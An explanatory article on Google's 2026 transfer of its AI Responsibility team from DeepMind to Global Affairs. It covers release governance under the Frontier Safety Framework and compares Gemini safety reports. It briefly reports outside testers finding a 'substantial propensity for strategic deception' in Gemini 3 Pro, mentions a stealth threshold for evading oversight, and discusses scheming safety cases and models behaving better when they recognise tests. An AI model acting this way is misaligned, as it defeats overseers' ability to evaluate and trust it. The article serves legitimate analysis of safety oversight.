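# Moving AI safety, ethics and policy teams from a research lab into its parent company

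## How a company decides that an AI model is safe to release

Companies that build large AI models employ people to find out, before a model goes on sale, whether it could cause serious harm. Other employees study how the models affect their users, or deal with the governments that might regulate them. Some of these employees work in the research lab that builds the models, and others work in the lab's parent company. Companies sometimes move a team from the lab to the parent, and people inside and outside the company argue over whether the team can still do its job there.

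In September 2026, Google moved the AI Responsibility team from Google DeepMind, the lab it owns that builds the Gemini models, to Global Affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team of about 90 people, led by Helen King, tests models for serious risks and studies their effects on people. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some people inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

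Whether such fears are justified depends on how the company makes its release decisions, which cover whether and when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Only a few of the many people who contribute to a release decision have the power to make it.

### Four kinds of work

The phrase "AI safety team" can cover four functions, and each needs something different from the company around it.

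Technical safety researchers look for ways to build models that do what their makers intend and that people can still supervise. They produce methods and papers, and much of their work concerns systems that do not exist yet. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) cites an April 2025 study on building artificial general intelligence safely. One approach it covers is using AI assistants to help people supervise stronger systems.

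Before a set launch date, risk evaluators have to assess whether a particular model, in its current form, could help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Someone then has to decide whether to act on their findings.

Ethics researchers study how AI affects people and society, including what may happen when millions of users take advice from an AI assistant. Public policy staff make the company's case to governments, track new laws and explain its practices to officials.

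The teams' work overlaps, which is one reason for the confusion. Google based one of its formal danger thresholds on ethics research into how chatbots manipulate people. Policy staff also present the safety process to outsiders. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides by DeepMind's head of product policy, explains how the lab reviews its own projects. An older DeepMind web page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, still described an ethics team that worked with charities and academics and a separate safety team that worked with other research labs.

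A change of department matters more for some safety, ethics and policy staff than for others. Evaluators need access to the unreleased model, computing power to run it and enough time to test it before launch. Ethics researchers need freedom to publish results the company may dislike. Policy staff mostly need to know the company's plans, so there is no obvious reason to keep them in a lab. Google placed the AI Responsibility team, which combines risk evaluation with ethics research, among public policy staff.

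### From training to release at Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google's rules for the most serious risks. The company first published it in May 2024 and released version 3.1 in April 2026. Other developers have similar documents; METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google wrote its rules and can revise them, subject to any duties the law adds.

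The framework is based on critical capability levels, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up or automate AI research. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

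Gemini 4 Argon shows how the steps fit together. Hindustan Times reported on the model at its limited release in *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

Testing begins while the model is still in development. Developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant through post-training, and each completed run can produce a new version. Google compares selected versions with the last one it examined in full, looking at size, type of input and scores on general benchmarks. It has committed to a full examination, called the critical capability assessment, before it first gives a new frontier model to anyone outside the company. A later version gets another only if it has meaningful new abilities and Google believes they could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Whoever makes that judgement must do so before the full tests have run, and needs to know what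 the developers changed.

The assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities. Evaluators give the model extra tools and computing time, because outsiders will probably do the same. They also check whether the model has reached an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the critical level so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. Reaching the threshold triggers a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but Google may also move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

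After testing Argon, Google could not rule out that the model without safeguards was approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological weapons, according to a company summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also could not rule out the tracked level for stealth, at which a model might get around basic oversight.

The company next adds safeguards, including security measures that protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and checking who the users are. Evaluators then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. If the model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the severe risk has fallen to an acceptable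 level.

What counts as acceptable is a matter of judgement, and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For misuse risks, Google also considers the safeguards on rival models. It reasons that its own release adds little danger if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. This is sound for a single decision, since holding back a model prevents little harm when an equivalent is easily available. But across an industry, the least careful developer lowers the standard for every company that reasons this way. Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for deploying models that reach the AI research levels.

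thezvi objects to the growing reliance on such overall judgements at all the large labs. They work, he argues, where people keep to the spirit of the rules, and fail completely where those in charge only want to look safe. He adds that the actual decisions have so far seemed reasonable to him.

Under the framework, a model that has reached one of the levels is released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Google DeepMind does not name that function. The framework's three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but does not specify who escalates what to whom. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin" and notes that the process still rests on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier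 Governance Framework*, by contrast, has a chapter on how responsibility for risk management is allocated.

Experts review AI launches at Google, and a body inside Google DeepMind called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to an account Google published in February 2026. This forum is probably the framework's unnamed governance function, though Google does not say so in either document. The account also omits who sits on the forum, how it settles disagreements and whether it has ever turned a model down. Products built on a model go through separate reviews.

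The Responsibility and Safety Council appears to advise on projects rather than decide whether a model is released. Google DeepMind's undated page *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as a long-standing internal review group co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King. It measures research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published ethical commitments, while "advising and partnering" with the teams concerned. That description mentions no power to veto a release, and Google does not include the council in its list of governance forums. Its influence probably comes earlier, when a project can still be changed. The Next Web (2023) described an internal committee at DeepMind where researchers, ethicists, engineers and policy staff discussed changes to research areas and projects in need of outside advice.

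Executive sign-off is the least documented step. Google (2025) mentions "leadership reviews" before and after launch. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads DeepMind and the Gemini models, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google does not explain in these documents whether he or Google's chief executive must approve a release or can overrule the forum. The AGI Futures Council, a group of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term questions but does not approve launches.

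A company can approve a model for limited release. Google gave Argon first to selected cyber defenders, without the guardrails on cyber work, and took part in a voluntary US government process for access before release. Hindustan Times reported that Google wanted stronger protection in four areas, including misuse and monitoring for misaligned behaviour, before it widened access. The framework also lets the governance function accept the risk of small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, without a full critical capability assessment.

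Google publishes a model card with the model, which briefly describes the model and its test results. A longer safety report covers risk tests and safeguards. For Argon, this is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has chapters on misuse, outside testing and loss of control. Monitoring continues after launch, and a material change to a safety case goes back to the governance function.

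### Who manages the team and who makes the decision

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's pay, budget, priorities and promotions. A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or stop something, such as a release, a publication or a contract. Decision rights often belong to people outside the team's reporting line, and a company can change either without changing the other.

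If the Launch Review forum still works as Google described it in February 2026, the people who test Gemini can report to Global Affairs while DeepMind keeps the power to release it. A company could also do the opposite, keeping its evaluators under the same manager but giving the forum's power to approve releases to the head of a product division. That change might matter more, but it could get far less publicity because no safety team would have moved.

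Reviewers sometimes have the authority to decide. Google's *AI Principles review process* describes an older procedure in which reviewers could decide whether Google would pursue an AI application at all, and a council of senior executives took over cases that affected several products. Advisers have less power, because a product team can proceed against their advice.

Even when a team has the right to veto a release, its reporting line still matters, because managers who control promotions can discourage its members from using it. King may be an example. If she still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, a DeepMind review body, then one of its two chairs now reports to managers in Global Affairs.

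### How a move could change a decision that stays put

Moving a team into the parent company can affect release decisions in three ways, even if the decision-maker and the formal rules stay the same. It can change how much evaluators see of a model, its training and its developers' plans. It can change how much of the evaluators' findings reaches the decision-maker, and how those findings are worded. It can also change how heavily the decision-maker weighs a reported risk against revenue, schedule and competition.

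A made-up example shows how each route works. Suppose evaluators with good access find a 2% chance that a release causes harm costing 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. A delay to fix the problem would remove the risk and cost 15, so the company delays. In general, it delays when *w* × *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of harm reported to the decider, *H* is the cost of the harm, *w* is the weight the decider gives to harm and *C* is the cost of delay.

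| Case (illustration) | Evaluators' estimate | Estimate the decider receives | Weight on harm | Loss the decider counts | Result at a delay cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, full report, full weight | 2% | 2% | 1 | 20 | Delay |
| Poorer access | 1% | 1% | 1 | 10 | Release |
| Finding softened on its way up | 2% | 1% | 1 | 10 | Release |
| Harm counted at half weight | 2% | 2% | 0.5 | 10 | Release |
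| Each of the three a tenth lower | 1.8% | 1.62% | 0.9 | 14.58 | Release |

Nobody in the last row behaves badly. The evaluators miss a little of the risk, a manager trims a little more and an executive discounts a little more. Together these reductions are enough for the company to release the model, because it does so once the counted loss falls by more than a quarter. A reorganisation of this kind matters most when the decision is close. If the true risk had been 10%, halving it would have left an expected loss of 50, and the company would still have delayed.

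Softening a finding does not require a false statement. "We could not rule out that the model is near the threshold" and "we found no proof that the model has reached the threshold" can both be true of the same tests, but a busy executive will draw different conclusions from them.

Evaluators with poorer access to a model might instead assume the worst and ask for more safeguards, which is roughly what a rule encourages if it requires safeguards whenever evaluators "cannot rule out" a danger. This depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company can release a model unless someone demonstrates a danger, poorer access makes release more likely.

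All the releases in the table look the same from outside, because in each case the company tested its model, found the risk acceptable and launched. The internal records differ. If the warning was softened, an early draft is more alarming than the final memo. If the decider gave the risk little weight, the records contain a clear warning that the decider read and set aside. If the testers had poorer access, no document contains the 2% figure, and only someone who repeated the tests with better access would find it.

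### Closeness and distance

The main argument for keeping evaluators near the developers is access. Google made this argument in an earlier reorganisation, when it moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to "be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported. Testers can miss what a model can do if they don't know how to draw it out, and the developers usually know most about that. Working closely also helps evaluators raise problems in time. Some safeguards have to be built in during training, so a warning two months before launch is more useful than a thorough memo in launch week. Developers share much of what they know in conversation, and a written promise of access does not easily replace that.

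People who want evaluators kept at a distance from developers worry that closeness distorts judgement. Evaluators who share managers, deadlines and friendships with developers may come to share their optimism, or may learn which findings are unwelcome. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case that developers write for themselves. They examined DeepMind's published argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its makers' wishes, and found new problems that materially affected the argument's scope. Google also has a history of central review. Under the procedure described in its *AI Governance reviews and operations*, a central team reviews the ethics of new AI before launch and consults in-house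 experts on matters such as security, privacy and human rights.

However, the evidence from Barrett and colleagues supports review from outside the company, and Global Affairs is a department of the same company. It is further from the developers than DeepMind is, but it has its own interests. Its staff must defend the company before lawmakers, and an alarming test result can make that harder. A team that moves there may face less pressure from the engineers' launch schedule but more from the need to defend the company. DIGITIMES reported staff worries about independence and the ability to find risks together, which are consistent with this possibility.

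The move could also help. Suppose, in the same illustration, that managers in the lab had been reporting the evaluators' 2% finding as 1.4%. The decider would count a loss of 14 and release the model. If the evaluators lose some access in the move and now find only 1.6%, but that figure reaches the decider unchanged, the decider would count a loss of 16 and delay the release. Determining which effect is larger in a given company requires evidence beyond its organisation chart.

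### Five questions

The same five questions can be put to Google's move, to earlier moves at other technology companies and to reorganisations in banking or spaceflight.

1. Whom did the team report to? The answer should go beyond the department's name to the managers who set pay and budgets, and to what those managers themselves had to deliver.
2. What could the team see? For an AI model this includes early versions, details of the training and the launch plan, as well as the computing power and time to use them.
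3. Could the team delay or stop anything? A right to give advice, a right to take a dispute to a higher level and a veto are very different powers, and a veto that nobody has ever used is hard to judge.
4. What was published? Test results let outsiders check part of the work. To check the decision as well, they would need to know who made it, what the evaluators recommended and whether anyone objected.
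5. What happened afterwards? Delayed launches, resignations, accidents and reversals all count as evidence, but they rarely have a single cause. Google's transfer was part of a wider reorganisation and came soon after a change at the top of DeepMind. If Google's safety record worsens from here, the new leadership or the greater power of the models could explain it as well as the team's new department could.

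## Google moves DeepMind's AI Responsibility team to Global Affairs, 2026

On 5 August 2026, about three weeks before news of the transfer came out, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told Google DeepMind's staff that Demis Hassabis would stop running the lab. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In the memos Google published that day, Hassabis wrote that he was giving up daily management to focus on "the big picture" and help shape the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do practically any mental task a person can. He would still advise the lab's leaders.

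Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. He has worked at DeepMind for 13 years. His new job covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Google did not appoint a new chief executive of DeepMind. It abolished the title, according to an Observer article on the lab's founders.

Some staff saw the missing title as a sign that the lab was losing further influence inside Google, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson disputed this and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership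 and research autonomy.

The change probably affected release decisions less than it seemed to. One of the engineers told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases. Hassabis's personal standing is harder to replace, because he has a Nobel Prize and many people trusted him to look after powerful AI. A lab head with that standing can tell a chief executive that a model isn't ready and expect to be listened to. Kavukcuoglu may be able to do the same, but he started the job with Gemini 3.5 Pro months behind schedule and a memo from Pichai telling the lab to "continue to move fast".

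### The email of late August

In the last week of August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move the AI Responsibility team to Global Affairs. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* by Blueprint for Free Speech, a free-expression campaign group. Blueprint expected the transfer the following week and described it as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of the company.

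These reports all came out before the transfer. They are good evidence of what Google planned and how the staff reacted, but not of whether Google kept to the date or changed the terms at the last moment.

The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to find out whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build such a weapon. It also studies how people interact with chatbots and the psychological effects. According to DIGITIMES, staff feared they would find dangers, including cybersecurity threats, harder to spot.

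The team's weapons tests feed into the formal procedure of the Frontier Safety Framework, so a manager who dislikes an alarming result still has to deal with the response plan. The framework covers psychological research less fully. It has a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, but none for loneliness or emotional dependence. If researchers found that heavy users of a chatbot were withdrawing from their friends, the framework would not require Google to act, and the researchers would have to persuade managers or publish. Control over publication therefore matters more for the psychological research, and a lobbying department has an obvious interest in what the company publishes about its own products.

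Researchers who study chatbot users also need usage data. Google moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind in 2024 to speed up the deployment of new models, Mobile World Live reported, so the lab probably controls much of that data. Once the researchers are in Global Affairs, they will have to request it from another department.

### What stayed in the lab

Google kept its technical safety research in DeepMind. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer. These researchers need regular contact with the people who train the models.

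The evaluators do too, and they also need contact with the safety researchers. Suppose one of Legg's researchers notices that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. The evaluators need to know this at once, because it casts doubt on their results. They would probably hear about it within days if they shared a lab with the researchers, but if they were in a different department, someone would have to remember to tell them.

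The safety researchers could also make up for some of what the evaluators lose. They still see Gemini from inside the lab and could warn about problems that a team in Global Affairs had missed. But Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, so they would be warning the executive responsible for releasing Gemini.

DeepMind had already put some safety staff under the same manager as its lawyers and policy staff before the transfer. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, describes Lue as vice-president of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. He had earlier been the lab's general counsel. Whether King's team was among those he managed is unclear. If it was, the evaluators already had a policy executive above them, and the important change was that the head of the lab, one level above that executive, was no longer in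 their reporting line.

### The objections and Google's answer

Staff raised their objections with their managers before the move. They feared for their independence. They also feared they would know less about what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind. Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech.

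The most specific of these claims is the worry about research questions, which concerns access. If the developers decide to let a chatbot remember a user's conversations for months, an evaluator who hears about the plan well before launch can design a study of long-term attachment. An evaluator who receives the finished model three weeks before launch can study only three weeks of use, even though both formally have full access to the model.

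Independence is harder to assess, because the team was part of Google before the move and still is. The staff probably used the word to mean the freedom to choose their topics and report what they find, whatever the company's public position. The danger is that findings will be softened or left unwritten when the team reports them upward. Managers in a policy department choose words for officials as part of their job, and they know that an internal memo can surface in a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry. They have good reason to prefer cautious wording, or a phone call that leaves no written record.

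Google may have refused the requests to stay at DeepMind because it wanted to keep a working team together. If half the weapons testers had stayed behind, Global Affairs would have had too few people to run the testing programme. We can learn more from the requests than from the refusals. People who knew the work well thought they could do it better in the lab, or that their careers would go better there. A research post at DeepMind is more prestigious than a post in a policy department, so the wish to stay was not necessarily a judgement about safety.

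The public accounts do not give the number of people who asked to stay. The number matters because rival AI companies have been hiring from DeepMind all year, and unhappy evaluators could move to one of them. A team that loses its most experienced testers will find fewer problems, even with perfect access.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products". This argument is sensible, because Google uses Gemini in its chatbot, Search and other products, and a team that tests only the model may assume that someone else has checked the products built around it. Putting the teams together could expose such gaps. It could also improve reporting to executives, who may pay more attention to one clear assessment than to several partial ones. But a single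 assessment is easier to soften than separate reports from several teams, since a manager who wants to play down a danger would have to persuade all of them.

Google moved responsibility staff the other way in 2024, and its *Building for our AI future* gave closeness to the models as the reason. In 2026, the company wanted the teams closer to one another. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict, and Google's statement doesn't explain why its priority changed. By using the word "inform", Google promises the team only an advisory role, without a veto.

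Assurances to the team about access, computing power, headcount and publication would each meet part of the objections, but each has a weakness. A promise of access rarely extends to the developers' informal conversations. Computing power is scarcest just before a launch, when the developers want it too, so a promised share is most useful if someone outside the lab can enforce it. A headcount guarantee preserves the team's size initially, but there may be more models to test next year, and a post can stay vacant for months without anyone formally cutting it. Freedom to publish depends on who gives final approval and how quickly, because a study of a chatbot does the public little good if it appears after Google has replaced that chatbot.

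Promises of this kind would protect what the evaluators can see and what they can tell people outside Google. They would have little effect on how much weight Google gives to the risks they report, because Google could keep every promise and still decide that a reported risk was worth taking.

### From the launch schedule to the lobbyists

By August 2026, DeepMind built the Gemini models and ran the Gemini app, and Pichai wanted it to speed up. Evaluators who stayed there would have ultimately reported to the executive responsible for shipping products. The transfer puts them under the executive responsible for lobbying. Critics of the move tend to assume that the lab was the better place for the evaluators, but that was easier to believe when DeepMind was mainly a research institute.

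| Top of the reporting line | Until 5 August | After 5 August | After the transfer, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models and app | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |
| Technical AGI safety teams | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |
| AI Responsibility team | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Head of Global Affairs |
| Lowest manager over both developers and evaluators | Hassabis or below | Kavukcuoglu or below | Probably Pichai |

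The bottom row matters when evaluators and developers can't resolve a disagreement, because the dispute can then go up both management chains until it reaches someone who manages both groups. After 5 August, Kavukcuoglu could have settled an argument about his own launch without Pichai hearing of it. After the transfer, the chains meet higher up, so the person who settles the argument is no longer the one running the launch. That is an advantage, although Pichai is hardly neutral, since he answers to shareholders for Gemini's success.

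However, fewer disputes may reach Pichai. Inside the lab, a worried evaluator had to convince King and perhaps one or two managers above her. In Global Affairs, the head of the department would have to challenge the head of DeepMind in front of Pichai, their shared boss, over a technical finding that a policy executive may not be able to judge personally. Executives are reluctant to do that, especially to a colleague whose help they need on other matters. Pichai would probably still hear about a clear and serious danger, but might not hear about a borderline finding.

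How Global Affairs weighs a risk will depend on the kind of risk. Its staff would have to face lawmakers after a disaster, so they have strong reasons to stop a model that could help with a biological attack, perhaps stronger than those of a product manager with a launch date to meet. Psychological harm builds up slowly and is hard to trace to one release. The political trouble often starts when someone publishes a study, so a lobbyist may see the study, rather than the harm, as the problem. Considering only how it weighs risks, Global Affairs may be a better home than the lab for the weapons testers and a worse one for the researchers who study chatbot users. The weapons testers would benefit only if they still saw enough of Gemini to find the dangers.

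Global Affairs has also included compliance staff as well as lobbyists. In early 2024, its office of compliance and integrity housed an earlier Google team that reviewed AI projects, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. An evaluator would have good reason to prefer reporting to a compliance chief, who has to make sure the company follows the rules, over reporting to a head of government relations, who tries to influence what the rules are. The branch of Global Affairs that receives King's team may therefore matter as much as the move itself.

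The transfer also changes Kavukcuoglu's incentives. While the evaluators worked in his lab, his organisation both built the model and checked it, so a missed danger was its failure on both counts. With the evaluators elsewhere, he can argue for an early launch and leave Global Affairs to object. This division can work well if the objecting side has real power, as it does in a court, but the accounts of the transfer mention no new right for Global Affairs to delay or stop a release.

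### How independent was the lab?

DeepMind was already the part of Google that makes its main AI product when it lost the AI Responsibility team in 2026, though people who regret the move often speak of the lab's lost independence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, and the lab has been part of the company ever since. In 2023, Google merged it with its in-house research unit, Google Brain. That year, Alphabet also began counting DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the category for ventures with less immediate impact, because other businesses were now using its technology, as Fortune (2023) reported.

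DeepMind had some practical separation from its owner. It had its own chief executive, legal staff and policy staff, and many of its people worked in London, thousands of miles from Google's headquarters. One engineer told Nolan that colleagues were upset about losing "some of the separation from Alphabet and identity as DeepMind", and called the August changes a small step that continued a trend.

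A lab's separation from its parent company can protect safety work, because a lab head with his own budget and reputation can back an evaluator before anyone at headquarters has formed a view. But DeepMind's separation protected evaluators only from Google. When the lab itself wanted to launch, the separation didn't help them and may have made it harder to appeal to anyone else. Staff who wanted to stay in DeepMind in August 2026 would have remained in a lab that had just lost its chief executive and, according to some of its engineers, was also becoming less separate from Google.

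### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September, about two weeks after the planned transfer, Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and research on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor. He runs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The first publications covered economic policy, the transparency of AI reasoning, global access and human flourishing. According to the French article *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, there were five pieces, one of them a reprint of a framework Hassabis had presented in July.

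The institute's directors take the dangers of AI seriously in their public statements. In their launch essay, they predict that AI will soon close its remaining gaps with human abilities. They name cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg told the Financial Times that safety controls must keep up with AI's capabilities. He called a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering".

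None of this gives the institute a say in releases. Two of its directors, Hassabis and Legg, co-founded DeepMind, but neither runs Gemini day to day. Hassabis advises, and Legg leads safety research. They can argue publicly for caution, but Kavukcuoglu oversees the models and has to deliver them. Their views could still affect how Google weighs caution against delivery, because Hassabis has said that he will work closely with Pichai on AGI. Outsiders cannot see how often Pichai takes his advice on launches.

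The institute might help with publication. It accepts work by people at Google and DeepMind as well as outside researchers, and attaches a notice that the pieces do not represent Google's official view. This could help a researcher in Global Affairs, whose new department presents that view. A researcher with an awkward finding about chatbots could in principle offer it there, but senior Google executives edit the submissions and choose what to publish. An essay on how society should prepare for AGI also differs from test results for a named model that millions of people already use.

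### The council and the missing terms

It is unclear whether King and Lila Ibrahim still co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google's August memos, which dealt with the top posts, do not mention it.

The effect of the transfer depends partly on who now chairs the council. If King still does, she will hear about projects while the developers can still change them, and can tell her team what to look for. That would restore some of the access the evaluators feared losing. If Ibrahim now chairs it alone, or with someone else from DeepMind, the evaluators have lost this early source of information as well as their place in the lab.

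Public accounts of the move also omit which executive in Global Affairs will set King's budget, whether King has a seat on the Launch Review forum, and who will approve the team's papers. Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by early August, so the evaluators may have changed departments while they were preparing to test it. Any trouble they had with access in September could have been a temporary effect of the move or the start of a lasting one.

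The team's publications will be the easiest part of its work for outsiders to follow. If it keeps publishing studies of chatbot users, including some with results that embarrass Google, the fear that Global Affairs would silence it will look exaggerated. If it stops, the reason will be harder to determine. Global Affairs might have blocked the papers, but the researchers might equally have left or lost access to the products they used to study.

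## Google's safety reports before and after the move

Google published safety documents for its Gemini models before and after the planned transfer of September 2026. Comparing them is the closest thing available to a test of the move's effects. If the move weakened the evaluators' work, the newer documents might come out later, cover fewer dangers or explain less. This comparison is rough because several teams contribute to each document and Gemini 4 Argon is the only major model released since.

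### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April, a spokesperson told the magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a model card.

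A short model card followed in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. In a version updated on 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company published a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. Under this rule, Google could let the public use a model for months before the full report was due by calling it "experimental" or "preview". When the technical report appeared, it covered the model's architecture and performance first and the safety evaluations last.

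In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model in time. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes late also tested late. The evaluators worked inside DeepMind throughout the dispute, so having them in the lab did not guarantee prompt publication.

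### A new yardstick for Gemini 3 Pro

Google was quicker to report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that spends longer reasoning. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google released the model. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

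That history appears in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate report on severe risks that is roughly two dozen pages long. The report is dated November 2025, so it followed the model's release on 18 November by at most 12 days. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels. It came closest on cyber attacks, where it passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack.

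Google rewrote the definition of its weapons level between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. The old version, quoted in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, required a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a "mass casualty event". The new one refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached under the old one, although it did better than Deep Think on a standard set of biology questions. The revised framework may be better calibrated to real-world harm, as Google argued, but the change makes the two results hard to compare. Google revised the framework again in April 2026, before it tested Argon.

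Google's safety reporting included some unwelcome findings. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that the model was too poor at stealth for this to cause severe harm. The testers, whom Google did not name, had examined a similar earlier version of the model.

### Argon's release and report

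On 30 September 2026, about four weeks after the planned transfer, Google began a limited release of Argon to vetted cyber defenders. Paying developers and subscribers were to get it next, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety. Anca Dragan has led safety and alignment research at DeepMind, so a scientist associated with the lab, rather than a policy executive, introduced the results to the public. The safety report is 217 pages long, and the model card is 14.

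| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | March 2025, experimental | November 2025 | September 2026, vetted users |
| Wait for the first safety document | About three weeks | At most 12 days | 13 days |
| Length | Short card, technical report later | Roughly two dozen pages | 217 pages, plus a 14-page card |
| Weapons | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold, under a new definition | Google could not rule out that it was approaching the critical level for biology |
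| Cyber attacks | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached | Google could not rule out that it was approaching the critical level |
| Outside testing | External raters tested the Gemini app | Unnamed specialist groups | Separate sections for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation |
| Account of the approval | None in the preview card's introduction | "We deemed" it acceptable | Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" |

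The waiting times for the last two models look similar, but different people were exposed to risk. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in the weeks before its model card appeared, whereas Google initially restricted Argon to users it had vetted. However, the defenders received a version of Argon without cyber guardrails before outsiders could read the safety report.

Google disclosed much more about its tests than about who decided that a model was acceptable. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reported how many times it shuffled the answers to a multiple-choice question, but it said the model was acceptable without naming the forum or executive responsible for that decision. The line about launch thresholds in Argon's model card raises similar questions about who set the thresholds and who decided that the model had met them.

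### Testing for chemical and biological weapons

The weapons assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the part of the report closest to the transferred team's work. It takes up about 12 pages, compared with fewer than three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google described the basic assessment method in the earlier report and expanded it for Argon.

Evaluators start with threat modelling. They use published research, past cases, expert surveys and their own judgement to describe scenarios in which a model could help someone cause severe harm. They then estimate how much harm the model's help might add. Google calls these estimates "highly uncertain" because there have been few attacks to learn from.

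Next, the evaluators compare the model's abilities with the critical level. For Gemini 3 Pro, they began with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with complex laboratory procedures. A low score is reassuring because an attacker would need this knowledge, but a high score proves less because knowledge alone is not enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined eight labs' biological risk tests and found that models soon get top marks on the public question sets, though it is unclear what this implies about the real risk.

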